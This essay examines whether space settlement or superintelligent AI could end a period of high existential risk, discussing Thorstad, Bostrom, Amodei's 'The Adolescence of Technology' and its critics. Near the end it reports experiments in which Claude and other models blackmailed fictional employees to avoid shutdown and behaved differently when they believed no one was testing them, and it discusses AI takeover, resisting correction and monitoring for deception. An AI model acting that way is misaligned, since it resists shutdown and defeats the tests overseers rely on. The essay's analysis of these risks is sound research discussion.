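In a 2018 *Futures* article quoted in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres calls "every second of delayed colonization" immensely desirable. Torres worries about suffering as well as survival, since wars between worlds could involve far more people than the Earth could ever hold. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković, 2018) replies that suffering deserves attention but that the Hobbesian picture is "largely flawed and unpersuasive". Ćirković is more worried that people will take this picture seriously and delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

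Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, shares some of both concerns. He considers settlement humanity's best chance of long-term survival, but thinks it could cause more harm than all the good humanity might otherwise achieve. He therefore wants people to start building a system of government for space now, though he doubts they will have a meaningful one in time.

How much a delay would add to the risk of extinction depends on which dangers settlements would reduce. If they protected people only from natural disasters, and those carried a 0.01% risk of extinction per century, a delay of a thousand years would add about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction. If the local risk were 10% and the shared risk 5%, as in the first example, each century without other settlements would carry a 14.5% risk instead of about 5%. Waiting would then be very dangerous, unless people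 used the time to make both risks much smaller. But if most of the danger comes from hostile AI, a delay would add much less risk, because the settlements probably wouldn't have protected anyone from it.

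## Superintelligent AI as an end to the period

Settling other planets might do little to protect humanity from a hostile AI, which many pessimists consider the largest single danger. Yet many people who expect existential risk to fall think the cause will be superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in practically all domains. Thorstad leaves this possibility out of his case against the time of perils hypothesis.

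### The argument step by step

The argument has five steps:

1. If research continues, people will build a superintelligence.
2. It will quickly develop most of the important technologies that humanity still lacks.
3. It will either cause an existential catastrophe or serve good ends.
4. If it serves good ends, it will foresee later dangers and prevent them.
5. Existential risk will therefore fall sharply and stay low.

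Bostrom's completion conjecture supports the claim that people will eventually build a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence*, he also argues that it would speed up other inventions and protect people from many dangers. It could defend the Earth against asteroids and natural pandemics, make fewer mistakes with new technology, and judge better when to take precautions. He would therefore prefer superintelligence to arrive before molecular nanotechnology, since a well-designed superintelligence would make nanotechnology safer and nanotechnology would not do the same for superintelligence.

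Bostrom expects superintelligence to end the dangers of war and rivalry if it forms a singleton, a condition missing from the five steps. He also discusses futures with many competing AI systems, so he doesn't treat catastrophe and success as the only possible outcomes.

Later writers add claims about timing and permanence. Amodei expects AI to surpass people at nearly everything within a few years. MacAskill's account of lock-in suggests why an AI's protection might last, though a bad regime could last for the same reason. In his reply to Thorstad, Bentham's Bulldog relies on the argument.

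In Thorstad's model, the value of reducing existential risk this century depends heavily on how far superintelligence would lower the risk in later centuries. If the risk is 20% this century and superintelligence then lowers it to 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 200v, where v is the value of one century. If superintelligence lowers the later risk only to 1% per century, the same cut is worth 2v.

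### *The Adolescence of Technology*

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, applied Sagan's phrase to AI in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay opens with the scene from the film *Contact* in which the astronomer wants to ask the aliens how they survived. Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" and doubts that our social and political systems are mature enough to handle it.

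He defines powerful AI as a system, probably similar to today's language models, that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person could do through a computer, including directing experiments and controlling robots, and it works independently on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its developers can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

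Outperforming Nobel Prize winners in most fields is a lower standard than superintelligence. A system could meet it without being able to keep a civilization safe for thousands of years.

Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should worry about. He sorts the dangers into five groups.

| Group of risks | What could happen | Main remedies in the essay |
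|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | AI systems pursue aims of their own and overpower humanity | Train a stable character, inspect how models work inside, monitor them, publish problems, require transparency by law |
| Misuse for destruction | AI guides an untrained person through making a biological weapon | Block dangerous answers, screen orders for DNA, develop faster vaccines and better air purification |
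| Misuse for seizing power | A government uses AI surveillance and armed drones to make its rule permanent | Deny advanced chips to China's government, strengthen democracies, restrict what democracies do to their own citizens |
| Economic disruption | AI displaces half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and wealth becomes extremely concentrated | Collect better data, find new work for employees, give more to charity, tax progressively |
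| Indirect effects | Very rapid progress in biology goes wrong, or people lose their sense of purpose | Use trustworthy AI to anticipate and prevent the problems |

The last remedy comes closest to the argument that superintelligence will end the dangerous period. Amodei hopes people can use AI to "anticipate and prevent" later problems, but only if they can trust it not to kill them, no oppressive government controls it, and it really works on their behalf. He says success is not guaranteed even then.

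Near the end of the essay, he imagines thousands of worlds where a species survives industrialization and nuclear weapons, then faces its "hardest and final challenge" when it builds machines that think. He doesn't argue that this challenge would be the last. His own list of indirect effects suggests that a civilization would face many new problems soon after overcoming it, since he expects a century of progress within a decade.

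He thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, though some of his remedies conflict. Building AI slowly enough to make it safe could let authoritarian countries catch up. The tools democracies need against those countries could also help democratic leaders become tyrants, and an overreaction to terrorism could produce a surveillance state. He proposes denying chips to authoritarian governments, which would give democracies a lead of a few years that they could use to work on safety.

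Passing the test also requires people close to the technology to tell the truth about it, and enough others to accept financial and personal sacrifices. Amodei says the outcome will depend on our character and determination as a species. Like Sagan, he therefore treats survival as a matter of judgement as well as capability, and neither gives a way to measure whether people have enough judgement.

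### How critics responded

In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) observes that Amodei had voiced most of these concerns for years. Kahn calls the essay partly a "novella-length marketing message", because many of its remedies match what distinguishes Anthropic from its competitors, but does not accuse Amodei of insincerity. Frazier (2026) also points to Amodei's financial stake in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, a mostly favorable review for policymakers. He adds that the essay gradually stops distinguishing powerful AI from ordinary AI, which could encourage lawmakers to regulate both the same way.

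Amodei's interests are a good reason to check his claims about Anthropic's progress and safety measures, but they don't show that his arguments about danger are wrong.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the AI blogger thezvi objects that Amodei misrepresents people who are more worried than he is. Amodei rejects the view that AI will inevitably seek power, partly because he thinks it assumes an AI with a single narrow goal. He says real models have complicated, humanlike personalities. The blogger quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who replies that the number of goals makes no difference, because an AI that wants a hundred things has as much use for power as an AI that wants one.

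Yudkowsky is right that having many goals doesn't make an AI safe. But Amodei also claims, based on experience with current models, that training can shape how a model pursues its goals, so that it doesn't always choose the most effective means. Zvi Mowshowitz expects such complications to disappear as AI becomes more capable, much as human experts lose their quirks in a field they have mastered. Nobody has tested either prediction on a superintelligence.

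His other main objection is that Amodei treats the country of geniuses as if its abilities would stay the same for years. Such systems would immediately work on better AI, so the decisive events might be over before most of the problems in the essay arose. Amodei describes this feedback and says AI may be only one or two years from building its successors without human help, but most of his analysis concerns AI at the level he defines. If stronger systems soon followed, people would have to make those safe too, so success with the first powerful AI would not end the danger.

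The same critic complains that the essay rules out costly action. In January, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI development "fundamentally untenable", though he allowed for a slight slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by September, he asked AI companies to slow down, which partly answers the complaint.

### One protector or several rivals

The five steps describe a single superintelligence, but several companies and countries are developing advanced AI, and perhaps none will gain control over the others. Even if each system served its owners well, the owners might still fight one another. The existing dangers of rivalry would then continue, and the weapons would be more powerful.

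Amodei doubts that rival AI systems would make the world safer by keeping one another in check, as some people think. Companies use similar training methods, so their systems could fail in the same way at the same time, and nearly all of them might even derive from a few underlying models. If attacking is easier than defending, a few hostile systems could also do great harm while all the others behaved well, and a failure rate of one in a million would produce 50 hostile systems among 50 million copies.

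thezvi adds that the balance of power between people depends on human limits. A person can be in only one place at a time, ages and dies, and has to persuade others to help. Healthy people also have fairly similar abilities. AI systems could differ much more, because an owner with enough computers could run thousands of times as many copies as a rival.

A stable balance could still be a bad outcome. Amodei fears that the world might divide into authoritarian blocs that cannot conquer one another, each using AI to suppress its own people. Humanity might survive under such an arrangement for a very long time without ever escaping it.

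Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that rival powers might later unite by treaty, because they could build a separate AI to enforce it. This would help ease each side's fear that the other will cheat, which has hindered disarmament. But the rivals would all have to agree on the enforcer's design and trust it with enough power to overrule them. They would in effect be creating a singleton, which carries a danger of irreversible tyranny.

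### Whose orders it follows

Controlling AI isn't enough to ensure that it serves good ends, because an AI that reliably obeys would obey a dictator just as it would a democratic government. thezvi points out that whoever controls an AI able to take over the world can use it to do so.

Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse to carry out orders. Amodei warns that AI would remove this limit on their power. A government could use drones that never disobey, software that identifies opponents from their conversations, and personalized propaganda that influences each citizen over years. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large datacentres, and finally AI companies, including his own.

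One reply is to prevent any small group from commanding the systems alone. Amodei wants more "fingers on the button" for autonomous weapons, and perhaps oversight from branches of government other than the executive. That oversight protects people only while those branches remain independent, and he notes that some democracies are already losing such safeguards.

Another reply is to build AI that refuses certain orders, whoever gives them. Anthropic trains its AI model, Claude, on a document it calls a constitution, which explains the values the company wants Claude to have. The document also contains a few absolute prohibitions, including one on helping to make biological weapons. An AI with firm values of this kind might refuse to help a tyrant.

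An AI that can refuse bad orders might also resist correction if its own values turned out to be wrong. Whoever wrote those values would also have great influence. The future would depend on the people in command if the AI were completely obedient, and on whether developers had trained it successfully if it were completely independent. Any compromise has to specify when the AI should refuse and who can overrule it, and people would need to get this right before the AI became too powerful to correct.

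### Does AI have to improve itself rapidly?

Many versions of the argument rely on the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. According to *Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's paper on the subject, each improvement the AI made to itself would make it better at improving itself further, and many rounds might follow in rapid succession.

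In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that this prediction rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". He thinks that neither Bostrom's *Superintelligence* nor a 2010 defence of the hypothesis by the philosopher David Chalmers justifies them.

One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Engineers have kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip at a fairly steady pace, but this now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A single slow task can also hold up a whole project, however fast the rest becomes. Enormous increases in computing power have often brought only steady, modest gains in performance, such as in chess programs.

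A simple example illustrates the dispute. Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the one before, and the first successor takes 12 months to build. If each further generation requires one and a half times as much research as the last, the successive generations take 12 months, 9 months, just under 7 months and so on. Their total never exceeds 48 months, so progress would accelerate until it met some physical limit. If each further generation instead requires three times as much research, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows down.

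Thorstad's evidence shows that research usually gets harder, but not whether this will slow research more than AI speeds it up. His opponents haven't shown that AI's effect will be larger. This is a good reason to reject confident predictions of an intelligence explosion, but not to assign one a negligible probability.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century's progress in a decade doesn't depend on how the dispute is resolved, because it doesn't require AI to improve its own software or become vastly more intelligent than people.

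Superintelligence could also end the dangerous period even if it arrived gradually, provided humanity survived until then. If it took five centuries and existential risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would have about a 33% chance of surviving that long. Slow progress would also give rivals more time to catch up, making a single protector less likely. But it would give people more time to find and correct mistakes, so the transition to superintelligence might be safer. Someone who accepts Thorstad's argument should therefore expect less sudden danger from AI and less help from it in the near future.

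### When it might arrive

Even people who worry about powerful AI disagree about how soon it will arrive. In January 2026, Amodei saw a "decent chance" that it would arrive within one or two years and a very strong chance that it would within the next few. thezvi, who is more worried than Amodei about the danger, put the chance of it arriving by the end of 2027 below 10%. Both estimates are for powerful AI as Amodei defines it, so superintelligence might take longer.

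The date depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research, and much of the evidence comes from the AI companies themselves. Amodei wrote in January that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and substantially speeding up its work. Kahn recalls that Amodei predicted in early 2025 that AI would write up to 90% of all code within six to nine months. This proved largely true at Anthropic, which said Claude had written almost all of its Cowork tool. In most other businesses, however, AI wrote about 20% to 40% of the code.

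AI can write most of a company's code without making its research much faster. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI does it instantly, the project finishes only twice as fast. Choosing good questions, running large experiments and judging the results would take as long as before, unless AI helped with those too.

### Progress in AI and later safety

Faster AI progress makes it more likely that people will build superintelligence soon and gives them less time to prepare, but it is not evidence that existential risk would fall afterwards. Such evidence would have to show that developers can control much more capable systems, that those systems can prevent dangers, not just predict them, and that the protection would last.

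The evidence about control is mixed. Amodei reports that in experiments, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees when Anthropic's researchers told it that they would shut it down. Models from other leading companies often did the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that researchers were testing it, and another model behaved worse when researchers altered its beliefs so that it thought nobody was testing it. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how a model will behave elsewhere.

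More hopefully, researchers can now identify tens of millions of features inside Claude that correspond to ideas people understand. They use such methods to look for deception before releasing a model. But they have used them only on systems far weaker than a superintelligence, which might be much harder to understand.

Predicted dangers also can't always be prevented. Amodei expects defence against biological attacks to remain difficult, because a pathogen spreads by itself while governments have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for millions of people. He thinks future technology might change this, and he is more hopeful about defence against cyberattacks.

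People sometimes fail to prevent dangers that they already understand. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers of custom DNA filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Better predictions would not have solved that problem. A superintelligence that only gave advice would still need people to follow that advice. If it could force them to, it would have the powers of a singleton.

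Lasting protection would also require each generation of AI to pass on its good aims to the next. If AI systems build one new generation a year, and each has a 99% chance of preserving those aims, the aims have only about a 37% chance of surviving a century. If the chance of failure is instead one in 10,000 per generation, the aims have about a 99% chance of surviving a century but only about a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years. A superintelligence might check its successors far more carefully than people could, correct their mistakes, or decide not to build any successors. People probably could not verify its work, so they would have to trust its judgement about whether its successors were safe.
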